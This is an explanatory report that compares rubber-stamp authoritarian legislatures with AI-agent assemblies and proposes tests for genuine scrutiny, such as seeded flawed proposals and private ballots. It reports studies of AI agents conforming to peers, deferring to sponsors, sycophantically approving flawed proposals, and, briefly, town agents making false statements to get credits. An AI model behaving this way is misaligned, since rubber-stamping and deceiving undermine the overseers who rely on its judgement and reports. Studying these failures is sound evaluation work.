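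When the Cold War ended, many dictators lost foreign backing and needed domestic allies more. In countries that depended on a single export, the yearly chance that a dictator without a legislature would create one rose from 3.6% to 6.9%. This is further support for the idea that dictators create legislatures when they need domestic allies, but Western governments also began to press for elections around then, which could have had the same effect.

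If this theory is right, members of an authoritarian parliament may watch the ruler closely and still approve every bill. They are checking that the ruler keeps a bargain with them, and they can do that without asking whether a law is good for anyone else.

### Finding out what people are angry about

Rulers also need to know where their policies are failing, but subordinates have reasons to hide bad news. Delegates can bring complaints from the provinces. *Nodding or Needling* (Malesky and Schuler, 2010) studied this in Vietnam, where the National Assembly had never vetoed a law and had only twice rejected a Communist Party nominee for a ministerial or leadership post.

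Twice a year, Vietnamese delegates question ministers on live television. Malesky and Schuler collected transcripts of four sessions from the assembly elected in 2007 and recorded whether each question criticised the government, raised a local issue or mentioned voters. To check their judgement of what counted as criticism, they had journalists who covered the assembly rate every question too.

The delegates asked 776 questions, of which 31% were critical, 17% raised local issues and 20% mentioned voters. During the economic crisis of March 2008, 58% of the 87 questions addressed to the finance ministry were critical.

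Which delegates asked questions depended on who had nominated them and whether they worked full-time for the assembly or came only for its sessions. Central party and state bodies in Hanoi nominated some candidates, and provincial commissions nominated the rest. The table shows Malesky and Schuler's estimates for each group, adjusted for differences such as age, education and career.

| Type of delegate | Delegates | Questions per delegate | Share of questions that were critical |
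|---|---|---|---|
| Local, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% |

Full-time local delegates ran offices in their provinces and met voters regularly. The last column counts a delegate who never spoke as having asked no critical questions, which explains part of the full-time local delegates' lead. Among delegates who did speak, the difference in criticism was no longer statistically significant. Delegates who had won close elections also criticised more often, but the journalists didn't rate them as significantly harsher. Malesky and Schuler suggest that some of the criticism may have been a performance for voters.

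The paper presents these results as evidence for co-optation, because the most independent delegates tended to speak up most. The questions could also inform the leadership. After delegates challenged a deputy prime minister about a Chinese-run bauxite mine, the party promised the assembly regular written reports on the project. Some analysts have linked the dismissal of two ministers to their poor performances in these sessions. These are single cases, and the leaders may have had other reasons to act.

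A later experiment tested more directly whether delegates respond to the public. Before a session in 2018, Todd, Malesky and colleagues gave randomly chosen delegates information about citizens' views (*Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes*, 2021). Those delegates prepared more for the debate and were more likely to speak, although the evidence on what they said was mixed. Publicity helps less reliably. *Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, 2014) found that delegates who received heavy publicity took part less.

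None of this criticism threatened the government's bills. Only 162 of the 493 delegates asked a question in the four sessions, and Vietnamese call the silent ones "nodding delegates". The 331 silent delegates could have passed an ordinary bill even if every speaker had voted against it. In 2008, when the government wanted to merge the province of Ha Tay into Hanoi, many delegates strongly criticised the plan in debate, and the leadership won by calling on the silent delegates to vote for it.

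Silence is also common in democracies, so it doesn't prove that members are obedient. In the first 38 days of Britain's 1958–59 parliamentary session, 52% of members asked no oral question. In Vietnam, the party controls how many critics there are, which is more telling than members' silence. It can raise the number by allowing more local nominations, closer elections and full-time seats, and lower it by restricting these.

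### Rewarding the members

A seat can also be worth money. *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament* (Truex 2014) found that more than 500 NPC deputies were chief executives and tested whether holding a seat helped their companies.

Large and successful companies are more likely to get a seat, so comparing companies with and without one would be misleading. Truex therefore gave more weight to companies without a seat that resembled those with one, so that the two groups matched on financial measures from before the 2008–2012 congress. Truex then compared how the groups performed during that congress.

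A seat added 1.5 percentage points to a company's annual returns and 3 to 4 percentage points to its operating profit margin. For a company with annual sales of 1 billion yuan, the higher margin would mean an extra 30 to 40 million yuan in operating profit. The method can't rule out that the party gave seats to companies it already expected to do well, or planned to help anyway.

Truex attributes the gains in deputies' company performance mainly to reputation, not necessarily to influence over policy. Banks, customers and officials may take a seat as a sign that a company has political backing. A deputy would then have good reason to avoid trouble and little reason to study bills. Truex measured company performance, though, so the study doesn't show how these deputies voted or why.

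Rewards of this kind don't explain every such parliament. Malesky and Schuler note that Vietnamese delegates earned little and had almost no control over the budget. Some business owners may have run for the assembly to get closer to top decision-makers.

### Showing strength

A ruler may also want the unanimous vote itself. A lopsided result can discourage potential challengers by suggesting that they would stand alone. It can do this even if everyone suspects that some votes are insincere, because it shows that the ruler can get thousands of prominent people to vote as required.

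China's 2018 vote on term limits looks like an example. The South China Morning Post reported that the high approval rate gave the controversial changes a "veneer of universal support". State media used the result in this way. CGTN's *China's top legislature passes constitutional amendment* (2018) describes a secret ballot in which Xi voted first, and reports that the deputies agreed the change reflected the wishes of the party and the people.

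Constitutional amendments need the support of two-thirds of the delegates, so this one would have passed with nearly a thousand fewer votes. But if the aim was to display support for Xi, those extra votes mattered. The Three Gorges Dam was approved with 67%, and a result that low would have embarrassed him.

This explanation is hard to test, because a leader who wants a show of unity and one who is truly popular may get the same result. Malesky and Schuler add that research on such signals mostly concerns why dictators hold elections and try to win them by large margins. It makes few predictions about what delegates do once they are seated.

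### Whether these parliaments are only decoration

Many observers think all this gives the parliaments too much credit. Tiezzi (2023) notes that people abroad often dismiss the NPC as a meaningless "rubber-stamp legislature". Truex found that NPC seats are valuable, but also said in an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he "wouldn't call it a forum for debate". The NPC's 3,000 members have about eight days to make a hundred decisions.

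*The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, published by the American research institute CSIS, says that committees of China's National People's Congress (NPC) started some legislation and held substantive hearings in earlier decades, and that individual deputies sometimes promoted policies of their own. CSIS considers that period over or nearly so, and finds it hard to see the NPC now as anything but a rubber stamp.

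The large sums dictators spend on parliaments don't by themselves show that these bodies are more than window dressing, though this is a common argument. A ruler may be willing to pay for a good display, as the display theory implies, or may keep an inherited parliament because closing it would cause trouble.

In Vietnam's National Assembly, delegates from close races criticise ministers more than those with safe seats, which they would have little reason to do if the assembly were only for show. In China, the yearly session comes at the end of a longer process. A smaller standing committee usually considers a bill three times, and most drafts go online for public comment, so amendments and delays are more likely at these stages than in the final vote.

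The sceptics may still be right about some parliaments at some times. The Politburo did real work in the 1920s and very little in the 1940s under much the same rules. Wei says the party increasingly picks NPC delegates for their loyalty, which would make them less useful as a source of bad news. A parliament's past influence is therefore weak evidence that it has any now.

### Work that isn't oversight

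An assembly that approves everything may be settling disputes before the vote, reassuring allies or collecting complaints. Riethmüller's two explanations leave these out. But each serves the ruler or the members, and an assembly can do all of them well while passing laws that harm everyone else.

Some of the reasons authoritarian rulers keep these legislatures have no close equivalent in an AI assembly. The Claude town had no ruler who needed to buy off opponents or fear a coup. Its votes may have been useful in other ways, for instance by letting each agent know which rules the others had accepted. That could help ten agents work together even if none of them had examined the rules closely.

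Operators of AI assemblies have powers much like those of the party in Vietnam. They choose the members, write their instructions and decide what happens after a rejection. A lack of opposition may therefore reflect the operators' own choices. Stalin's Politburo also raises the question of whether operators would accept a rejection they disagreed with. If they would overrule it, the vote is only advisory, however carefully the members consider it.

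Advice can still be valuable. The Vietnamese leadership heard the objections to the Ha Tay merger because delegates spoke before they voted. An operator can likewise collect the complaints and warnings that members raise in discussion and follow up the serious ones, even when the proposal passed easily. The operator would still need some other way to stop a bad proposal.

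## How dissent is suppressed and where researchers still find it

A leader hears criticism only if someone is willing to voice it. A member who dislikes a bill may vote for it anyway because everyone else seems to support it. If enough members do this, an assembly can unanimously pass a bill that most of them oppose. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term **preference falsification** for stating a preference in public that differs from one's private preference.

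### How unanimity can hide opposition

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models people who must publicly back either the government or the opposition. By a private preference, Kuran means the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Let x stand for that preference, from 0 for someone who fully agrees with the government to 1 for someone who fully agrees with the opposition. Let S be the share of people whom this person expects to back the opposition in public. The two choices are then worth:

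- **Backing the government:** f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- **Backing the opposition:** F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F are the social rewards of belonging to each side, such as company and support, and each grows with the size of its side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. Neither sum includes the benefits of living under a better government, because one person's stance has too little influence to bring one about.

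People therefore change sides once they expect enough others to do so, and the more they dislike the government, the fewer others they need. Suppose all ten members of an assembly privately oppose a measure, but each will object openly only after a certain number of others have.

| How many others each member waits for | Open objections |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
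| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 |

In the first assembly, nobody is willing to object first, so the measure passes 10–0. In the second, one member has become angry enough to object alone. The member waiting for one other objector then joins, followed by the member waiting for two, and so on until all ten object. The third assembly has the same angry member, but the member who waited for two others in the second assembly waits for three here, so the opposition stops at two.

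The new consensus after such a switch can be misleading too, because in Kuran's model people who mildly prefer the old government also change sides once enough others have.

Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Khomeini's French visa ran only until April 1979, and in December 1978 his aides were still looking for another place of exile for him. Kuran later applied the idea to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments gave those governments "an aura of invincibility".

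Surprise alone doesn't prove the theory, because people's real views can also change quickly. A proper test would need a record of what people privately thought at the time, which is hard to get under a dictatorship.

The theory also doesn't imply that every unanimous assembly is about to revolt. In some of Kuran's examples, people's views and the rewards for loyalty rule out a revolution, however large the shock. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) describes computer simulations designed to test the model's account of why sudden collapses are possible but rare.

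### A Vietnamese experiment with publicity

If members hold back because of who might hear them, publicity could make them quieter. Supporters of open government usually expect the opposite, since voters can reward or punish politicians whose work they can see. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested the effect of publicity in Vietnam's National Assembly, where party-controlled boards strongly influence who runs and against whom.

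Working with VietnamNet, Vietnam's leading online newspaper, the researchers randomly chose 144 delegates and gave each a web page with a profile, the delegate's speeches and questions from the June 2010 session, and a scorecard that counted questions and criticisms of the government. Another 318 delegates had no page. Vietnam already published transcripts, but in files of two hundred pages or more, so few voters could have worked out what their own delegate had said.

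On average, the pages did not change how many questions delegates asked ministers or how critical those questions were. The researchers then looked at provinces where more people could read the pages. The table, calculated from their published estimates, shows the effect of having a page, compared with the previous session.

| Internet subscriptions per 100 residents | Questions per delegate | Share of questions that were critical |
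|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (least connected province) | +0.2 | +2 points |
| 1.3 (average) | 0 | +0.4 points |
| 8 (Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City) | −1.2 | −12 points |

In the best-connected places, delegates with pages also gave about 0.6 more speeches on draft laws, and such speeches rarely embarrass a minister. Publicity seems to have led them to shift their effort from risky criticism to safer work.

Malesky and colleagues attribute this to what the leaders want from the assembly. Leaders can learn about problems from criticism made in a contained setting. If the public hears the same criticism, it also learns that the elite is divided, which in Kuran's terms could raise people's estimate of how many others would join an opposition. Delegates who understand this have good reason to keep quiet when more people are watching.

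Anderson (2013) disputes the conclusion in the World Bank paper *Sunshine works*, arguing that the same results predict a net benefit from publicity. More than 80% of delegates worked in settings where the estimated effect was positive, though statistically insignificant. Anderson also notes that the two groups of delegates differed before the experiment began. The first objection is strong because the estimated effect turns negative only above about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 people. The evidence that publicity silences delegates therefore comes mainly from a few well-connected places, which may be unusual in other ways.

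The 2011 election offers some evidence that being visible hurt delegates. About 36% of all delegates were nominated again, but those with pages were 9.5 percentage points less likely to be. A gap that large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in ten. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages, so the gap more likely came from the officials who choose candidates.

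Among renominated delegates with pages, each question asked in the session lowered the estimated chance of a later promotion by nearly 5 percentage points, from a base of 22%. Delegates without pages showed no such drop. But this comparison covers only 164 people, who decided for themselves how much to speak.

Vietnam doesn't publish how individual delegates vote, so Malesky and colleagues couldn't tell whether publicity changed any votes. Todd and colleagues had the same problem in their later experiment. Researchers who study such parliaments have to look for dissent in something other than individual votes.

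### Rewritten and delayed bills

Researchers can look for dissent in the text of bills. *Authoritarian Amendments* (Noble, 2020) examines why authoritarian parliaments sometimes change government bills significantly, using 837 bills from Russia's president or government that became law between 2008 and 2013. In a summary for The Conversation, *Russia*, Noble reports that amendment was the norm. One bill entered parliament in June 2013 as two pages on registering aircraft and left in October as 65 pages, much of it on tax.

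Noble traced these changes to disputes among ministers, although they look like the work of an active parliament. The cabinet sometimes rushes a bill to parliament before ministers have agreed on the details. A minister left out of the discussion may also learn of a bill only when it reaches parliament. The ministers then fight over the text during its passage, and legislators may simply ratify what the ministers settle on.

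Amendments can also reflect what the leadership wants. Yang and colleagues compared 133 Chinese bills with the laws they became between 2008 and 2023, and found larger changes when the party and the public were paying attention.

Both studies cover only bills that became law, so they omit any that the government withdrew because of resistance. The amount of rewriting is also only a rough measure of conflict, since deleting one sentence may settle a bitter dispute and adding sixty pages may be uncontroversial.

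Disagreement can also delay a bill without changing it. Truex found that 48% of Chinese laws were not passed within the period set in legislative plans, and that about 12% took more than ten years, according to the abstract in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight* (2018). Truex attributes the differences in timing to divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden public attention, using China's Food Safety Law as the main case. The National People's Congress has never voted down a bill, but resistance evidently keeps some bills from a vote for years.

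A delay is even harder to interpret than an amendment. The law may have been a low priority or difficult to draft. If there was a conflict, it may have been between leaders or ministries. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that any delegate objected. As with the surveillance court's revised applications, the final vote doesn't show whether there was a conflict or what caused it.

### Hard questions, abstentions and an open split

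Questions to ministers come from the delegates themselves, so they are better evidence of what delegates are willing to say. But they reveal little about bills. Only 197 of the 1,260 questions that Vietnamese delegates asked between 2007 and 2011 mentioned legislation.

Researchers can also misjudge how tough a question is on a minister. One delegate asked the information minister what could be done for phone customers who were charged incorrectly for calls and had nobody to complain to. The minister didn't answer. When the delegate repeated the question, the minister had to admit to having no information and ask the assembly for details. Malesky and colleagues classed the question as uncritical because it didn't attack anyone's performance, though it plainly embarrassed the minister.

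Abstaining lets a member withhold support without openly opposing the leadership. An approval rate that leaves out abstentions can therefore leave out most of the dissent. In the Chinese vote on the Three Gorges Dam, 67% of all delegates voted in favor, but so did 91% of those who voted for or against. Some of the 664 who abstained may have had no opinion, so counting every abstention as dissent can overstate opposition.

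In June 2010, Vietnam's assembly rejected the prime minister's plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway, with 38% of the votes in favour, 42% against and 20% abstaining. The assembly had never before rejected legislation from the prime minister or president, so until then an observer could have taken its record as proof that it was unable to do so.

East Germany's parliament, the Volkskammer, had its first split vote in 1972, on a law allowing abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. Fourteen members voted no and eight abstained. German History in Documents and Images' *Legalizing First Trimester Abortions in the GDR* (1972) reproduces a report, written for a Politburo member, on the reaction within the CDU, a Christian party allied with the ruling communists. The report describes widespread opposition to abortion among Christians with close ties to the church, far more than the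 22 votes suggest.

The press didn't reveal which parties the dissenters belonged to, and one CDU member was considering leaving the party because he couldn't tell whether its representatives had opposed the law. But a preacher from Halle said the vote proved that East Germans could express their opinions freely "at the highest level", and some citizens thought it had increased the Volkskammer's authority. The Politburo's informant had reason to stress such praise, but it shows how a small split can help a regime, since the law still passed and the parliament looked more independent. An occasional no vote is therefore weak evidence that members are free to defeat a bill.

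### What could discourage an AI agent from voting no

Training, instructions, rewards inside the simulation and other members' votes could all discourage AI agents from opposing a proposal, even though the agents have no careers to protect and can't go to prison.

Training, like a party's choice of candidates, happens before the assembly meets and can favour agreeable members. But training that rewards agreement can change the view a model forms, whereas a delegate who looks loyal may still privately disagree.

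The operator's prompt can work like party instructions. In the simulated parliaments of Onami and colleagues, legislators from party lists nearly always voted with their party, as their prompts encouraged. In the Claude town, however, the prompt told agents not to vote for everything, so following that instruction would have produced more opposition. Much of what delegates fear under a dictatorship is never written down, but an operator can at least read the whole prompt.

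There is less evidence that rewards and threats inside the simulation suppress dissent. Emergence AI's agents gained Influence when others accepted their proposals, but the score had no practical effect. Agents could also vote to remove a member of the town, which would be a serious threat if they used it against critics. Pressure of this kind had no clear effect on approval in Rehm's small trial.

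The closest parallel is the influence of other members' votes. Like Kuran's model, De Marzo and colleagues' formula for AI groups includes both the size of each side and the individual's own preference. Suppose agents follow the majority with strength β = 3 and lean against the measure, with a preference of h = −0.2. An agent will back the measure 23% of the time if the others are evenly split, but 99% of the time if they all back it.

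If members of a large group can keep revising their positions, these values produce two stable outcomes: about 99% in favour, or almost unanimous opposition. The tipping point between them is about 65% in favour. A group at 99% would look firmly committed to a measure its members lean against, but it could reverse itself if enough of them changed their votes at once.

The numbers are only an illustration. In most AI assemblies, members vote once on each proposal instead of revising their votes, so the order of voting matters more, because the first few votes create the majority that later voters see. None of this applies if members can't see the tally before they vote.

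### Whether an agent has a view to hide

In Kuran's theory, people have a private view whether or not they reveal it. An AI agent may have no hidden view of a proposal because it forms one only when it votes, and the early tally may shape that view as much as the proposal does.

An operator can test whether the group influenced an agent's vote by asking copies of the agent about the proposal many times without showing them anyone else's opinion. If the copies reject it nine times in ten but the agent approves it in the assembly, the group probably changed the agent's vote, whether or not the agent was concealing a belief. If the copies split evenly, the agent had no settled view to suppress.

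Asking an agent in private doesn't remove every source of pressure. A secret ballot protects a human delegate because the party can't punish a vote it can't trace, but an agent's private answer is still shaped by its training and usually by its prompt. Private answers can therefore reveal the influence of other members, but not whether training had already made the agent agreeable.

Agents can tell others something that their own records contradict, as members of the Claude town did when they begged for credits, but those were false statements about money, not votes against their own judgement. A diary entry criticising a law that the agent then supported would be closer to preference falsification, although the model also generates the diary, which may not reflect what drove the vote.

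In Kuran's model, people also have a reason to stop pretending, because hiding their views is uncomfortable. There is no comparable evidence that agents grow frustrated over months of insincere votes. A sudden reversal in an AI assembly is more likely to come from a different set of early votes or from a new underlying model, which could change every member on the same day.

### Which signs of dissent carry over

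Tracing amendments also suits AI-run bodies, because software can record every draft and the comment that led to each change. Noble had to infer from statistics and case studies who was behind the Russian amendments, while an operator can often look it up. The operator should separate the changes that members requested from those that software required, such as repairs after Rehm's trial runs. Those repairs resemble the Russian ministers' amendments in that the text changes without any voting member having objected to it.

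Delay is a weaker sign of dissent in AI-run bodies than in Chinese lawmaking. A Chinese law that waits ten years may have powerful opponents, but an agent's proposal may wait only because too few members have walked to the town hall. The operator should still check proposals that never reach a decision. In the Claude town, more proposals failed to pass than the members can have voted down, so some failed without being voted down.

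A hard question from an agent is less informative than one from a delegate. Challenging a minister can be risky, so a delegate who does it probably cares about the issue. An agent risks little by asking, and some agents are instructed to ask. Anchor was assigned to provoke disagreement, so its objections reflect its prompt as well as its view of the proposal. Criticism is more informative when it comes from a member with no such role, especially one that would gain from the proposal.

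Abstentions can reveal dissent in AI-run bodies, as they do in human ones, only if the ballot offers them. Agents in Emergence AI's towns could vote for, vote against or not vote. An agent that didn't vote might have disliked the proposal, been busy elsewhere or arrived after the sixth vote in favour had closed the ballot. An explicit option to abstain, with a short reason, would separate these cases. The operator should then report abstentions next to the FOR share, since leaving them out made the Three Gorges vote look far closer to unanimous than it was.

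The publicity experiment would be easier to run on agents than on Vietnamese delegates. Malesky and colleagues had a single assembly, whose delegates came from very different provinces. An operator can start many copies of an AI assembly from the same point, show members each other's comments and votes in half of the copies, and compare how often members object. If the agents object equally rarely in both groups, visibility to their peers probably isn't keeping them quiet, though their training or prompt still could be.

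## Tests that separate agreement from deference and neglect

A voting record doesn't show how the members would have voted on a worse proposal, or on the same proposal from somebody else. An operator can find out by changing only the content or the proposer and holding the vote again. This is hard with people, who remember the first vote. With AI agents, the operator can save the state of an assembly, start several copies from that point and give each copy a different version of the ballot. The copies' decisions don't have to take effect in the real assembly.

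Agents can vote differently on the same text by chance, so each version needs several runs.

### Seeded proposals

A **seeded proposal** is a deliberately flawed proposal that an operator puts to an assembly to see whether the members reject it. The test has four steps:

1. The operator writes proposals that a member could plausibly have written, each with one serious flaw that a reader can find in the text, such as payments larger than the treasury.
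2. A person or a separate model confirms that each flaw is really there.
3. The operator submits these seeds to a copy of the assembly, mixed with ordinary proposals and under the names of ordinary members.
4. The members discuss and vote as usual, and the operator compares how often they approve each kind.

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, ran a similar test on simulated company boards made up entirely of GPT-4o agents. The proposals were either sound or persuasive but fatally flawed, for example because they broke a regulation or contained sums that didn't add up. The boards differed only in the attitude to AI that the prompt gave their members. Boards that trusted AI and boards that were sceptical of it each approved 97.5% of the sound proposals, but the trusting boards approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, while the sceptical boards approved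 14.9%.

Some of the proposals would have handed decisions to AI agents, and a member who trusts AI might sincerely support those. The trusting boards approved flawed proposals of this kind 27.8 percentage points more often than other flawed proposals, but the published rates imply that they still approved between 59% and 72% of the others.

Members may also approve a seeded proposal because they can't see what is wrong with it. The operator can test this by showing the proposal to a single copy of the members' model, without naming an author or showing any votes, and asking it to look for faults. If the copy finds the flaw and the assembly still approves the proposal, the members are not using an ability they have. If the copy misses the flaw too, the assembly needs a stronger model or better information.

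### Turning two approval rates into one number

Suppose two assemblies each approve 39 of 40 ordinary proposals. The operator then gives each assembly 20 seeds, and the first approves one while the second approves 18. Their records on ordinary proposals are identical, but only the first assembly is useful for stopping proposals like the seeds.

Psychologists measure this kind of difference with **d′** (pronounced "d prime"), the gap between two approval rates in standard-deviation units:

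d′ = z(approval rate for ordinary proposals) − z(approval rate for seeded proposals)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The measure assumes that an assembly forms an overall impression of each proposal and approves it if the impression is good enough. Impressions vary, but sound proposals make a better impression on average than unsound ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages.

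Both assemblies approve 97.5% of ordinary proposals, and z(97.5%) is 1.96. The first approves 5% of seeds, and z(5%) is −1.64, so its d′ is about 3.6. The second approves 90% of seeds, and z(90%) is 1.28, so its d′ is about 0.7. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the first assembly would pick the sound proposal over a flawed one in more than 99% of direct comparisons, and the second in about 68%.

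The table adds three of the boards that Mao and colleagues tested, with d′ calculated from their published rates.

| Assembly | Ordinary or sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 97.5% | 5% | 3.6 |
| Board sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% | 3.0 |
| Board whose prompt didn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 1.9 |
| Board that trusted AI | 97.5% | 86.5% | 0.9 |
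| Second example | 97.5% | 90% | 0.7 |

An operator should look at the approval rates for sound and flawed proposals as well as d′, which measures how well an assembly tells the two apart but not how lenient it is. An assembly that approves 98% of sound proposals and 84% of flawed ones has a d′ of about 1. An assembly that approves 50% and 16% has about the same d′ but lets through far fewer flawed proposals.

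Twenty seeds is a small sample. If an assembly approves none of them, its true approval rate for such proposals could still be near 14%, because an assembly with that rate would reject all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The operator needs 59 seeds with no approvals to bring that upper limit down to 5%, and 299 with no approvals to bring it down to 1%.

The two assemblies in the example still clearly differ. The usual 95% range for the first assembly's true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, and for the second's from 68% to 99%. But the figure of 3.6 is imprecise. If the first assembly's true rate were 25%, its d′ would be 2.6.

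These calculations also assume that the seeds are independent. Twenty proposals that all overspend the treasury mostly test one skill, much as ten votes from one model can amount to fewer than two independent votes.

### A motion and its opposite

The operator can also write two motions that can't both be right, such as one that taxes inactive agents and one that forbids any such tax, and give each to a separate copy of the assembly that doesn't know about the other motion. If both pass by large majorities, the motions' merits can't explain both results.

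Researchers apply the same idea to chatbots. The *ELEPHANT* framework (2025) measures how far models go to protect a user's self-image. One of its checks describes a moral conflict from one person's side and then from the other's. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that a model contradicts itself if it sides with both people.

The motions have to contradict each other, because a member who likes things as they are can consistently reject both a tax rise and a tax cut. For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Grok 4.20 voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote, which Barmettler calls an aversion to change. The proposals weren't exact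 opposites, so Grok's votes may reflect a consistent preference for the status quo, but they evidently depended little on a proposal's political direction.

Other models have the opposite record. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B, with no assigned persona, each backed 43 of 47 proposals. The paper links this to the left-of-centre lean that earlier studies found in such models. A habit of voting yes would produce the same record, and rewording each proposal to call for the opposite would show which explanation is right.

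Wording can produce a false result in this test. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, described the same choice to 82 models in two ways. In both versions, people who chose option B would die unless enough others chose it too. The models chose B 4.3% of the time when the text stressed the reader's own survival, and 68.8% when it stressed that everyone could survive. An operator should therefore word each motion in at least two ways and give weight to the result only if it holds in all of them. The operator should also vary the answer labels, because Braun found that models could lean towards "no" whatever it meant.

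### An altered clause

The operator can also change a single clause in a proposal that passed, instead of reversing the whole proposal, so that a careful member should vote differently. For example, the operator could rewrite the Claude town's inaction tax so that the money goes to the law's author instead of to active agents. The operator writes down the expected change in the vote beforehand, then gives the original and altered texts to separate copies of the assembly.

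Any edit might shift a few votes, so a third version should contain a change that doesn't affect the meaning, such as a reordered sentence. Only a shift larger than the one this version produces counts as evidence that the body responded to a change in substance.

In Rehm's replay of a fishery law, members reacted much less to a deferred expulsion than to an immediate one. An operator should therefore alter several kinds of clause, including some whose effects come later or fall on other members.

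The operator can also alter the discussion. The European Parliament simulation replaced the real debates with invented ones to see whether the models' votes depended more on the debate or on the politician they were playing. If an assembly's members still vote the same way after a debate full of serious objections, they are not using the debate to decide.

### Private and public ballots

To find out whether members follow each other, the operator can compare how they vote alone and in the group:

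1. Before any discussion, a copy of each member, with its usual role and memories, votes on the text without seeing the author or anyone else's opinion.
2. The members hold their discussion.
3. New copies of the members vote in secret.
4. The members vote in public as usual.

A change between the first ballot and the secret one shows the effect of the discussion, which may be persuasion or deference. A change between the secret ballot and the public one shows the effect of making votes visible. The comparison works even for questions without a right answer, because it measures only whether the votes differ. Kasprova and colleagues note the same advantage of their sycophancy measure.

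*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared private and public decisions on 480 cases in areas such as hiring and workplace safety. Four copies of a model first decided alone whether to proceed, block or ask for a review, then decided again after reading scripted comments. The comments stated no votes but hinted that the group favoured a particular wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 77% correct to 29%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 78% to 61%. Gemini still scored 75% after neutral comments, so the hints caused most of its drop.

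The agents also had to guess what the others had decided in private. Gemini 3.5 Flash guessed the majority decision wrong 77% of the time. This resembles Kuran's account of people who go along with a policy because they overestimate its support. When the researchers revealed the real private decisions, Gemini corrected 95% of the answers that the comments had changed from right to wrong. But most of the private decisions were right, so the agents may simply have followed a majority that was right more often.

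A secret ballot held only after the discussion can be badly misleading. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in discussions of factual questions, with up to three of them repeating a false answer. Before the discussion, 0.2% of the other agents gave that answer. With three agents repeating it, the others endorsed it in 19.7% of their public messages but gave it in 51.6% of the private answers collected after each round. The ballot from before the discussion shows that the belief came from the discussion itself. Without that ballot, a reader might conclude that the group had sincerely come to believe the claim and was reluctant to say so.

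Copies of the members should cast the private ballots, because remembering an earlier answer can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted peers assert a wrong answer to a question that the agent had just answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. For Llama 3.1 8B, hiding the answer lowered the rate from 90% to 71%.

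### The same text under another sponsor

The operator can test deference to the author by submitting the same text to three copies of the assembly. One copy sees the real author's name, another sees the name of a less influential member, and the third sees no name. The operator should hide votes from all three copies or show them the same votes, so that only the name differs.

These tests need a version that names no author. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small models questions and then showed them a wrong answer repeated six times. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

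| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Naming experts added only 13 points. The expert panel and the request to double-check differed by 69 points, but most of that gap came from the repeated text. In an assembly, the operator should likewise measure the effect of a sponsor's authority only by comparing a named sponsor with none.

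Labels can matter much more when a model chooses between its own answer and a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), copies of one model debated questions, and each saw one other copy's answer. When the two disagreed, copies of Qwen 32B on a general knowledge test switched to the peer's answer more often than they kept their own, by 61 percentage points. When the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose, the gap fell to 2 points. Neither copy should be better than the other on average, so nearly all of the gap came from the labels.

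Sponsors can also influence votes on questions of value. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas and told them that a view came from the user, another AI or the model's own earlier answer. The models generally moved furthest towards views presented as their own. For most models, the researchers recorded the probability of each possible answer as well as the answer itself. An operator with access to these probabilities can detect a sponsor's influence even when it is too weak to change a vote.

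A sponsor effect isn't always a fault, since deference can be reasonable. The absence of a sponsor effect doesn't prove that a board scrutinised the proposals, either. Mao and colleagues labelled each proposal once as written by AI and once as written by a person. The label made no difference to the boards that trusted AI, and they approved most of the flawed proposals.

### One member replaced by a different model

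The operator can also rerun an assembly with one member running on a different model, keeping that member's role and memories. The test compares how the other members vote in the two runs, because a replacement that often votes no will lower the FOR share even if nobody else changes. If the operator replaces each member in turn, the group probably follows the member whose replacement changes the most votes among the others.

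*A deliberation experiment*, a tutorial for the LLMRagent software package, provides a small, ready-made version of such a test. Panels of three agents discuss a trial of the four-day week, then vote privately, each giving a one-sentence reason. The third member is either a finance director worried about costs or an even-handed personnel specialist. The tutorial changes this member's persona but keeps the same model, and it suggests repeating the experiment with models from other providers.

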